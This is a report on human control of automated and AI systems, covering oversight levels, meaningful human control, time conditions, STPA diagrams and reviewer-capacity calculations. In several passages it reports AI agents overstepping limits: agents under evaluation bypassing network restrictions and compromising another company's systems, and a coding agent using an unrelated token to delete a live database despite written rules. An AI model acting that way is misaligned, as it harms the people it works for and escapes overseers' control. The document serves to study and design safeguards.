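# Human control of automated systems at the operational, organisational and societal levels

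## What human control means and the three levels at which it is exercised

Human control of an automated system is the ability of people to set what the system is for, and to change or stop what it does before the outcome becomes final. Engineers and psychologists have studied it for decades in aircraft, nuclear power stations and factories. It has become more pressing as software has taken over decisions in medicine, driving, warfare and public administration, and as artificial intelligence (AI) agents have begun to carry out tasks with many steps without a person choosing each one. Several people usually share control of one system, and they hold different powers and work at different speeds. An account of human control therefore has to cover the board and the regulator as well as the operator.

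*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist who disagrees with a reading overrides it and changes the report for that patient. If wrong readings accumulate, the hospital's radiology committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the conditions it handles badly and report the fault to the vendor. Outside the hospital, a regulator with power over medical devices can take the product off the market.

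The radiologist, the committee and the regulator each control the tool, and none can do another's job. The radiologist can act in time to save a patient but sees too few scans to notice that the tool has been getting slowly worse for months. The committee can see the decline in its figures, but too late to help that patient. The regulator can protect patients in hospitals that haven't noticed the fault, though it may well be the last to hear of it.

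Wherever decisions are automated, people exercise control at three levels. At the operational level, people use the system, supervise it or approve its individual actions while it runs. At the organisational level, managers, safety staff and boards decide whether, where and within what limits it runs. At the societal level, legislatures, regulators, courts, independent examiners and voters set and enforce rules from outside the organisation. One person can hold roles at two levels. For example, a doctor who owns a small clinic may use an automated tool to read scans and also decide whether the clinic keeps it.

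### Where a person stands in the loop

The most familiar terms for human control describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop watches the system act and can intervene. When people are out of the loop, nobody approves actions or watches the system while it runs, and any control comes from limits set in advance, such as permissions, operating areas or spending caps. Many systems combine these arrangements. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, mention medical infusion pumps, which work within fixed dose ranges and flow rates while people also monitor them.

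A person in the loop can have very little control. Manheim and Homewood see only a veneer of human oversight when a person's whole job is to approve a decision that the computer has in effect already made. Supervision by a person on the loop fails for other reasons. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise. A language model that rewrites parts of a large program may work slowly enough to watch, but watching achieves little when even the program's developers often cannot tell what a change will do. People who supervise machines are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly.

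The vocabulary also leaves out everyone except the operator. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, repeats an example that Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting, used to make this point. Before taking off to bomb a military compound, a pilot receives the coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage, the recommended weapons, the points of aim and a forecast of cloud and heavy rain at night. Legal and military experts have already vetted the target. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound, the onboard computer proposes a moment for release, the pilot authorises it, and the bomb guides itself by satellite. In that weather the pilot cannot see the compound or compare the damage estimate with what is on the ground, and may be unable to tell afterwards what the bomb hit.

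Although the pilot was in the loop, Umbrello finds that nearly everything of consequence in the strike was beyond the pilot's control, and argues that the debate on autonomous weapons should look instead at how the military as an organisation controls its targeting. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, similarly criticises a recent framework for such weapons for treating the operator as the only human agent, when many other people shape what the weapon does.

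### Prevention and review

Human involvement can also be divided by timing. Manheim and Homewood reserve the word "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation, and use "oversight" for review after the fact or for policy and governance functions. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight aims to detect and repair them or to give someone a reason to prevent the next one. Appeals against automated decisions, liability for harm and reports of near misses are all forms of oversight. Oversight can also happen before launch, as in red-teaming, where a team attacks a system to find its weak points. But finding a fault protects nobody until someone uses a control to fix it or hold back the launch. For anyone designing oversight, the most useful part of this account is that inspectors need a connection to someone who can act on what they find.

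Whether a person oversees a system or is in its loop depends partly on where the system's boundary is drawn. For example, a human quality inspector may reject bad items at the end of an automated production line. If the system is only the machines, the inspector oversees them and repairs their errors afterwards, but if it also includes the inspector, the same person is in the loop. Manheim and Homewood accept both descriptions and treat the choice as a management decision that affects how people then run the line.

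Other writers define the terms differently. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks, and they measure its success by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The radiologist who overrides a reading is performing oversight in real time under that definition, but exercising control under the one Manheim and Homewood prefer.

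A broad usage avoids this dispute by letting "human control" cover every means by which people set a system's purpose and change or stop its actions in time. Oversight is one form of control, and means watching and reviewing a system or those who run it, and intervening when needed. The narrower usage's point about timing still holds. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent transfer it spots the next morning, but when a hospital discovers a missed haemorrhage at its monthly audit, the review can help only later patients.

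### Reasons and understanding

A person can be well placed to control a system and still control it badly. Campaigners and governments in the debate on autonomous weapons therefore asked for "meaningful" human control, a stricter standard than human presence, but did not agree on what made control meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a theory based on the work of Fischer and Ravizza, philosophers of free will who had asked when people control their own actions well enough to be responsible for them. Fischer and Ravizza answered that whatever produces the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. A phobia that keeps someone indoors while a neighbour needs help fails the first requirement, and brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the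 mechanism through which people act, and so derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, meaning that it would have behaved differently had those reasons or the facts been different. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature but not when only the humidity changes. Good results are not enough to prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that correctly sorted photographs of wolves and huskies by detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. For the scan tool, tracking means that, across a wide range of patients and machines, it would flag a bleed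 if there were one and would not if there were none. A tool that had learned to recognise the scanner in the emergency department, where bleeds are common, could score well without meeting either requirement.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The term comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

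The condition is demanding because the same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility for its use but overrate the weapon because they lack training. The weapon is outside meaningful human control even though everyone means well and all the necessary knowledge exists within the group. The same problem could arise in a hospital if the vendor's engineers know that the tool does poorly on children, but the clinical lead who has taken responsibility for it does not.

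The theory deliberately leaves open whose reasons a system should track, which allows for more than one level of control. Calvert reports that researchers studying driving have ranked the people around an automated car by their proximity to it. The driver is near the car and has reasons that bear on how it carries out a manoeuvre. Designers, regulators and society are further away, and their reasons bear on why it should follow one strategy rather than another. These more distant people can exert control without touching the vehicle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians. A separate lane may bring it under meaningful control without any change to its software.

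The theory has limits, some of which its authors point out. A system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to gain an advantage. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report the criticism that the concept is ill-defined, ignores the setting in which people operate a system and gives designers little concrete guidance. They add the requirement that a person's responsibility should match that person's ability and authority to control the system. This requirement is needed because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer from the tracing condition that someone will always be able and motivated to prevent harm, yet the condition as they state it concerns understanding. A safety engineer may understand a system perfectly and expect to take the blame for it, but have no power to switch it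 off.

### Goals and the capacity to reach them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set goals that one can plausibly attain, and then to attain them reliably. Goals that would come about anyway do not count, so nobody controls the sunrise. Goals attained by luck do not count either, so a lottery winner does not control the win. The definition shifts attention from the machine to its surroundings. For example, a hospital ultimately cares about finding bleeds rather than commanding the software that helps find them.

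Human control has four requirements. People must be able to set goals, and to drop or replace those that have failed. The system they use to pursue a goal needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also needs enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbances arise, which the cybernetics pioneer Ashby called requisite variety. If parts of the system have their own goals, those must be sufficiently aligned with the main goal. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a heater too weak for a blizzard lacks capacity, and so does a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. They also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do, since a powerful heater set never to run at full power is in practice a weaker heater.

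In the hospital, sensing means comparing the tool's readings with confirmed diagnoses, deciding means judging when the error rate has become unacceptable, and intervening means restricting or suspending the tool. Capacity includes the hours a senior radiologist has for audits and enough staff to read every scan unaided when the tool is suspended. A bonus for fast reporting would be a misaligned sub-goal, because it would reward radiologists for accepting readings they have not checked.

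Chin and colleagues express the definition as a function, f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably attain it. A person or group controls a given goal if the function returns "yes" for at least one system available to them. It follows that someone can control a goal without controlling all its sub-goals. For example, a delivery company can control whether its parcels arrive on time while each driver decides how to handle the truck. A claim that "humans are in control" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is in control and at what level.

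More control at one level can mean less at another. The philosopher Di Nucci calls this the control paradox, and Chin and colleagues give the example of managers who may have to leave knowledge workers free to think if they want a hard problem solved. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, if AI-generated fake evidence swamps a court, the court loses some of its ability to reach sound verdicts.

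Some social theorists would reject the whole approach. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that nobody can command a political system or a public debate from outside, only disturb it and adapt to its response. Chin and colleagues reply that the methods these critics recommend, such as observing a system closely and shaping the conditions it works under, amount to control if they reliably bring about the intended result. This is a good reply, but it greatly widens the concept of control to include any effective influence, whether or not those who exert it answer to anybody. A company could meet all four requirements for control even if the people its system affects meet none of them.

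### The three levels beside other layered schemes

Several researchers have sorted the people around a hazardous system into layers. Many such schemes derive from one that Rasmussen published in 1997 for analysing accidents. Gaube and colleagues build on it, dividing oversight by what people monitor and how they intervene: individual outputs in real time, the system's behaviour over many cases, or compliance with regulations and contracts. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum drew up a grid for autonomous weapons that crosses three layers (technical, socio-technical and governance) with the periods before, during and after use. Manheim and Homewood adopt this grid for AI in general. Chin and colleagues sort by scale, from individuals to humanity.

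| Scheme | Operational level | Organisational level | Societal level | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | Staff | Management and the organisation | Regulators, associations and government | Fits closely, but splits the upper levels more finely |
| Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum | Socio-technical layer, mainly during use | Part of the governance layer | The rest of the governance layer | The technical layer describes the machine, and governance joins insiders with outsiders |
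| Gaube and colleagues | Real-time oversight | Systemic oversight, and compliance staff | Largely outside the three layers, as wider legal influences | Compliance officers work inside the organisation but enforce rules from outside |
| Chin and colleagues | Individuals, in part | Coordinated groups such as companies | Governments, also coordinated groups, and humanity | Companies and governments share one scale, and individuals include people who never operate the system |

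The largest disagreement is over the boundary between the organisational and societal levels. Dividing the levels by scale puts a company and its regulator in the same class, since both are coordinated groups, and a single governance layer can include both a firm's safety committee and the ministry that licenses the firm. Anyone judging whether a check is independent needs to keep the two levels separate, because the organisation that wants the system to run pays the committee's members but not the ministry's officials.

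People at all three levels use technical tools such as sandboxes, speed limits and permission settings, so the technical layer is not a separate level of human control. For example, a regulator may require a spending cap on an AI agent, a manager may set the amount, and the person who runs the agent may lower it for one risky task.

People at every level can act before, during and after a system's use, so timing does not define the levels either. Before the scan tool is used, the regulator admits it to the market, the committee chooses which patients it may assess, and the radiologist trains on it. During use, the radiologist can override it, the clinical lead can suspend it, and the regulator can order its withdrawal. Afterwards, the radiologist reports faults, the hospital carries out an audit, and a court may hear a case. A table of levels against periods makes gaps in control easy to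 find, and one likely gap is at the societal level while a system is running.

Some cases do not fit neatly into the three levels. The vendor of the scan tool is a second organisation outside the hospital, not part of the societal level. It has its own managers and boards, and it controls things the hospital cannot, such as retraining the model. A frontier AI laboratory, one of the companies that build the most capable models, is often also the first user of its models. In an army, the state both operates the weapon and writes much of the law that governs it, so outside scrutiny has to come from courts, legislatures and other states. A patient has no role at the operational level and influences the tool mainly through complaints, courts and votes.

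The word "operational" has different meanings across this literature. Umbrello uses "operational level" to mean the planning and conduct of military operations by the armed forces as a whole. In this report, most of that is organisational control, and the pilot is at the operational level.

### Real authority

A job title at one of these levels does not by itself give a person control. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates technical control from institutional control. Technical control exists if somebody can monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control exists if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that these abilities should be used. Both are needed, because a system keeps running if nobody dares to press the stop button, or if everyone votes to halt it but nobody knows how.

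Real authority is a formal right to decide, together with the information, time, working means and independence a person needs to use it. It also includes answerability, which gives the holder a reason to use the right and lets others find out whether it was used well. The most important case in practice is stop authority, which is the right and the practical means to halt a system or a decision, rather than permission to recommend a halt. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply this distinction to the outside evaluators to whom Anthropic, a frontier AI laboratory, has promised employee-level access. These evaluators could examine a great deal and publish what they found, but the plan gives them no power to stop anything.

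Human control requires that overseers receive relevant information and understand what it means. Between May and July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, a frontier AI laboratory, bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Even if they had the right to halt the evaluations in May, they did not yet know that they had a strong reason to do so. Gaube and colleagues divide the requirement into three parts that can fail separately: the relevant signs must be available, the overseer must notice them, and the overseer must interpret them correctly.

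Human control requires enough time to act. Even good information can only support an inquiry if it arrives after the outcome is final. Drawing on cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people may keep formal authority over a system but lose practical control if it changes faster than they can understand it, challenge it and act. The time needed depends on the decision. A radiologist may have minutes and a regulator months, and either can be too slow to prevent the harm.

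Having working means to intervene requires more than a switch. Gaube and colleagues include access rights, skill, willingness to act and an intervention that is workable given its cost and the disruption it causes. A hospital that has let its night staff shrink because a tool sorts the scans may still have every right to suspend the tool but too few staff to manage without it.

Independence is the easiest condition for organisations to grant only on paper. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing it by asking who can dismiss the person and who pays them. They cite NASA, the American space agency, where a separate team checks software that astronauts' lives depend on. The team has separate managers and a separate budget because independence in one respect is not enough. By contrast, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's books while Enron was paying it millions,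 and both firms collapsed.

Answerability means having to explain a decision. An explanation alone may achieve nothing, and Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that it must be able to lead to a correction, a change in the institution or a penalty. Answerability can also fall on the wrong person. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight may make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. The pilot in the rain is close to that position, and so is a radiologist who must sign off more scans in an hour than anyone could read.

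Control is the capacity to alter an outcome, and a formal right only settles who may try, so a right alone is not even a weak form of control. Suppose a committee may suspend the scan tool but receives no error figures. The tool will keep running whether it is safe or dangerous, because the committee's decision cannot take its performance into account. In terms of the tracking condition, the system does not respond to the committee's reasons. An empty right can also do harm, because doctors, patients and regulators who believe that a committee is watching may become less vigilant, and after an accident the committee is a convenient target for blame.

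A formal right of control can still give leverage without the means to use it well. A committee that can suspend a tool can demand the error figures in return for leaving it on, while a committee without that power can only ask for them. The conditions for control can also be met to different degrees. Nobody has complete information, and Chin and colleagues are surely correct that no person or institution ever has absolute control. How fully each condition must be met depends on how fast the system acts, how bad the worst outcome would be and whether anyone could undo it.

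The evidence for these conditions is mostly indirect. Rosenbacke and colleagues base theirs on theories of governance and on practice in banking, aviation and other industries, and they concede that none of the theories proves their proposed remedies will work. But Gaube and colleagues, whose backgrounds are in psychology, computer science and law, arrive at much the same requirements for information, authority and workable intervention. Different conditions also tend to fail at different levels. The person at the screen usually sees the case most closely but has the least time to act, while boards and regulators have more time but get much of their information from the people they are supposed to check.

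## Deciding which decisions belong to which level

No level combines the closest view of a system with the most time to think, so putting a whole system under one level rarely works. Designers have to assign its decisions one at a time. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the decisions that the system makes or triggers.
2. For each decision, record how fast it takes effect, how often it occurs, whether anyone can reverse it, how bad the worst outcome would be and who knows enough to judge it.
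3. Choose a form of control: limits set in advance, approval of each action, watching with a right to intervene, later review, or a refusal to automate the decision.
4. Name the level that holds this control, and the person or body at that level.

### Listing and describing the decisions

Listing the decisions takes work because software makes choices that its users may not know about. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a naval pilot who aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile as part of a planned test. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. No component had failed, but apparently nobody knew that the software could choose the weapon.

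Distant consequences belong on the list too. In another of the handbook's cases, a car rental company in Washington state installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Because ferries move cars while they are parked, the device disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferry service came to a standstill until tow trucks removed them.

In the second step, the frequency of a decision determines how much human attention it would require, while its speed and reversibility determine whether that attention can help. Decisions made at different speeds often also require different knowledge. When an aircraft lands, the brake unit pulses the brakes if it detects a skid from the wheel speeds. The flight crew decides when to brake, and disables the unit if it malfunctions. Air traffic control keeps aircraft apart, which no crew could do alone because it does not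 manage the other flights.

### The time condition

People can prevent a harm by intervening only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm becomes irreversible

with the clock starting when the system begins to go wrong. The left side includes queues, meetings and signatures as well as thought.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) define control as lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes within the time needed to prevent serious harm. They used public documents to model a generic frontier AI laboratory in which an agent writes internal code. In one scenario, safety staff order an agent's shutdown after it has already produced harmful output. The alert may have waited in a queue, or staff may have understood it at once and then had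 to wait for the organisation's own procedure. The published material they drew on includes a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. An agent that takes 4,000 actions a day at an even rate would take about 83 in that time.

When harm accumulates gradually, a late intervention can still prevent some of it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady rate, someone who stopped it after 30 seconds would have saved about 70% of the files, while someone who first checked after two minutes would have saved none.

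Harm may also remain reversible long after the action is over. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before traders can react, which would make the traders' authority meaningless. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, notes that such crashes have cost billions of dollars within minutes, but that market managers with adequate trade logs can often repair the damage. The same crash can therefore fail the time condition at the level of the trader, who is too slow to stop it, and meet it at the level of the exchange, which may still be in time to undo part of it.

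If the condition fails, a designer can try to shorten the left side by improving alarms or giving stop authority to someone closer to the system. Lengthening the right side is often cheaper. For example, a bank can hold a large transfer overnight, and a storage company can wait some days before erasing what a customer has deleted. Neither remedy helps with an airbag or a pacemaker, which Shneiderman lists among the devices that leave no time for human intervention. Control of these devices has to rely on limits set in advance, and people exercise it by designing and testing the devices and monitoring them in use.

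A higher level has to own those limits, because the person running the system usually wants to finish a task and so has a reason to loosen any limit that gets in the way. That person also sees too few cases to judge whether the limit is in the right place. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public record of frontier AI laboratories describes access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated tests and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), but does not identify who writes the policies that these enforce. Those policies matter because even a sandbox that works well restrains very little if its permissions are generous. The public record also identifies someone who may expand an AI system's deployment, but nobody who may reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that such people may exist inside the companies.

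Limits carry their own risk, because whoever writes them has to foresee the circumstances. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after touchdown, unless it detected that the plane was on the ground. This was meant to stop pilots from engaging them in flight. On a very wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water and the software did not detect the landing. The pilots could not use the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. If a decision is too fast for people to intervene and its circumstances vary too much for anyone to write a safe limit, the remaining choice is not to automate it.

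### Choosing a form of control and naming its holder

Approval suits decisions that are rare and hard to reverse. It avoids the time condition, since nothing happens until a person agrees, but each approval takes up that person's time. Watching with a right to intervene works when the time condition holds by a wide margin. Later review is enough for frequent, small errors that someone can still correct. The table applies the procedure to a company's coding agent, using assumed figures.

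| Decision | Times a day | Worst outcome | Time until harm is final | Who can judge it | Form of control | Level that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read files and run tests in a sandbox | 3,400 | Wasted computing time | No lasting harm | Developers | Limits set in advance, then later review | Organisational |
| Change code not yet in use | 580 | A fault reaches customers | Hours or days, until release | Developers | Watching with a right to intervene | Operational |
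| Delete live data | 20 | Customers lose their records | Seconds | The manager responsible for the data | Approval of each action | Operational, under an organisational rule |
| Widen its own permissions | 0 | Every other limit fails | Seconds | Security staff | Refusal to automate | Organisational |

The manager in the third row has two roles. Approving one deletion is operational control, even if a senior person does it, while requiring approval for every deletion is organisational control. That requirement should remain in force when the manager is on holiday.

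Some decisions in other tables will belong to the societal level. The best guide is who would bear the harm. Carlucci and colleagues separate a developer's losses from society's when someone steals an AI model. The developer loses intellectual property, while everyone else may face the model's uncontrolled spread. A company can reasonably accept the risk to its own intellectual property, but it has no standing to accept the risk of uncontrolled spread for the public, so a legislature or regulator should set at least the outer limits.

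Hazard analysis cannot settle whether to automate at all. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) say that their framework in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* takes the existence of an AI system as given and does not address whether anyone should train or deploy it. That judgement also depends on what the decision is for and what people are owed, so the procedure needs to include refusing to automate as an explicit option.

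### Scales of automation

Sheridan and Verplank published the best-known scale of how far to automate a task in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and acts without involving the person.

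The scale is most useful for making designers specify what happens when the person does not respond. At level 5 the system takes no action, while at level 6 it goes ahead. Two screens with the same buttons can differ in this one respect. The veto at level 6 is useful only if its time limit satisfies the time condition.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the idea by separating four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The hospital's scan tool automates much of the analysis and leaves the choice to the radiologist. They also stressed that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it, so a designer has to consider its effects on workload, attention and skill.

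Shneiderman objects that a single scale from human control to automation implies that more of one means less of the other. He puts them on separate axes and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both. A surgical robot, for instance, is heavily automated yet gives the surgeon finer control over an incision. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels of automation more seriously than expected, and in 2012 the US Defense Science Board called them attractive but unproductive as a basis for planning development. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the two-axis scheme and distinguishes the risks of too much automation from those of too much human control. Shneiderman's example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers left an automatic flight-control system out of the manual and did not train pilots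 to override it. Too much human control is also dangerous, so some railways have systems that prevent drivers from speeding on curves.

Another objection is empirical. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex workplaces, where predictions often differ from observations.

Shneiderman is right that the trade-off between automation and human control is not inevitable, though his examples show only that high levels of both can coexist, not how often they do. He also needs to specify whose control his second axis measures. He places the airbag low on human control, and nobody in the car does control it, but engineers choose the force that triggers it and regulators can require tests of it. Most of the control has moved to other levels. The old scale cannot show this because it describes only one person and one computer, and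 leaves out a manager who sets a spending cap. It is still a good way to describe a single row of the table.

### Drawing the arrangement

Once each decision has been assigned to a person or organisation, a diagram shows whether they can do their jobs. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson, is one way to draw such a diagram. It assumes that accidents can arise from interactions between parts of a system, including people and organisations, even when every part works as intended.

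The analysis begins with losses, which are outcomes the people concerned find unacceptable, and hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to losses in bad conditions. For a company with a coding agent, one loss is the deletion of customers' booking records, and a corresponding hazard is that an agent working on a test can reach live data. The opposite of the hazard is a constraint the system must satisfy, in this case that agents working on tests cannot reach live data.

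The next step is to draw a diagram in which height represents authority, so each controller sits above whatever it controls. Downward arrows are commands and upward arrows are feedback. Each controller also has a model of what it controls, which may be wrong. Leveson and Thomas use each controller's duties to work out what feedback it needs. For example, a flight crew that must disable a faulty brake unit has to know that it is faulty, so the design needs a fault signal. The coding agent's diagram, from top to bottom, might contain the following.

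| Controller | Commands going down | Feedback coming up |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Legal requirements, orders to withdraw a product | Incident reports, audit results |
| Managers and safety staff | Permissions, spending caps, suspension of the agent | Numbers of alerts, delay from alert to intervention, exceptions granted |
| Developers and reviewers | Tasks, approvals, orders to stop | Proposed actions and their likely effects |
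| AI agent | Changes to code and data | Test results, error messages |

The agent appears as a controller because it sends commands to the company's code and data, but the developers also control it. Barrett and colleagues consider this double role typical of AI in such systems.

According to Leveson and Thomas, the drawing alone can make flaws obvious. Someone may be able to give commands but get no feedback to help them choose a safe one, like the committee that can suspend a scan tool but never receives its error figures. Someone else may receive alerts but have no power to act on them. Two controllers may be able to send conflicting orders with no way to detect the conflict. An arrow means only that a channel exists, so the analyst still has to ask whether people will use it and whether anyone will obey.

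The diagram also shows that someone must decide who can stop an operation. If several operators can each abort it directly, the first to see danger can act, but each may assume that another will. Going through a chain of command makes responsibility clearer but takes longer. Fast systems leave little time to intervene, which favours giving several people the power to stop them and reserving the power to restart them for a higher level.

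In the third step, the analyst identifies the circumstances in which each command would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas hold that a command can be unsafe in only four ways: it is missing when needed, it is given when it is harmful, it is given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong duration. For example, managers may fail to suspend the coding agent while it is deleting records, or suspend it halfway through a data transfer and leave the database inconsistent. They may also suspend it too late, or lift the suspension before anyone has found the fault.

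The fourth step is to look for causes, such as the queued alert and the slow procedure that Carlucci and colleagues identified. They concede that other analysts working from the same documents could draw a different structure and find different hazards. STPA also covers worst cases rather than how often they occur. Analysts can use it to establish that a reviewer needs time to judge an action, but they must calculate separately whether the reviewer has that time.

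### Counting the reviewers

Suppose a company wants a person to approve each of its agent's 4,000 daily actions, and each approval takes 2 minutes. The approvals would take 8,000 minutes a day, or about 133 hours. If a reviewer has 6 productive hours a day, the company needs 23 reviewers, and few companies would buy an agent that required that many.

Now suppose an automatic monitor flags 5% of the actions and holds them until a reviewer clears them. At 10 minutes each, reviewing these 200 actions takes about 33 hours and requires 6 reviewers. A fixed rule sends the 20 irreversible actions to a manager whether or not the monitor flags them. At 15 minutes each, these take 5 hours, which is most of the manager's productive day. The company also needs a trained deputy for the manager's days off.

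The saving comes from the unflagged 95%, about 3,800 actions a day, which run without prior review (apart from any irreversible ones that the manager sees). If one in a thousand of these is harmful, nearly four harmful actions go through every day. Each should be reversible if someone finds it. The 6 reviewers have a combined 160 minutes a day left over, enough to check 16 unflagged actions. Reviewers miss some faults, but even if they recognised every fault they saw, they would find a harmful action only about once every two months.

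Whoever set the monitor's threshold has accepted this risk, partly on behalf of customers. That person should be a named manager who has seen an estimate of what the monitor misses and has signed off on the risk. But it could easily be an engineer who chose 5% because 6 people could handle that much, and then nobody with the authority to accept the risk has considered it.

The decision also goes out of date. If the agent's work doubles to 8,000 actions and the team stays the same size, reviewers have just over 5 minutes for each flagged action instead of 10. They can avoid this by setting the monitor to flag a smaller share of actions, but then more actions go through without human review. For this reason, Carlucci and colleagues recommend that auditors track the volume of agent-written changes against reviewers' capacity.

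The whole calculation depends on sorting the actions correctly, because an irreversible action that the rule wrongly classes as harmless never reaches the manager.

### Approval and permissions in the PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It was working in a staging environment, which developers use for tests, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for another credential and found a token, a piece of text that works as a key, in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted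 PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. One rule, which the agent later quoted, prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. It referred to commands in git, a system for managing versions of code, so it did not clearly cover databases. The token allowed any operation. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete live data. Railway's interface did not require confirmation before deleting data.

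A written instruction to ask first works only if the agent recognises that an action is dangerous and then stops, whereas a token that cannot delete data protects the data even if the agent fails to do so. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but if this one is accurate, even an agent that meant to follow the rule might have gone ahead, because it had misjudged what the action would do. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

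Approval can also be enforced. Crane called for confirmations that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a text message to a person, and for tokens limited to particular operations. Each confirmation takes someone's attention, and people who approve many requests may start to do so out of habit. A limited token needs no attention once it is set up, but it also blocks deletions that the company wants. A sensible design would give the agent a limited token for everyday work and keep enforced approval for the few deletions it needs.

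Nobody watching could have intervened within nine seconds. Railway was able to recover the data because it also kept disaster backups elsewhere. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a total wait of two days. The chief executive told Leib that the agent had used an old interface without the delay that Railway applied to deletions elsewhere, and that the company had since added it. By the time the data was restored, some of the harm could not be undone. On the Saturday morning, customers had arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories and emails.

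Crane blamed Railway and Cursor, while many critics replied that PocketOS was also at fault. In PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, Crane acknowledges that keeping a production key on a company computer was a mistake. The procedure divides the responsibility more precisely. By Crane's account, PocketOS could not have narrowed the token's permissions because Railway had not offered that option despite years of requests, so that decision belonged to Railway. PocketOS's managers could have kept the key away from the agent and stored a recent backup outside Railway, but they needed to make both decisions before the agent ran. They also lacked feedback that an STPA diagram would have required. Nothing on the screen warned Crane, when he created the token, that it could delete live data, so nobody at PocketOS knew about that risk or had accepted it.

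## Giving the people who work with the system the means to intervene

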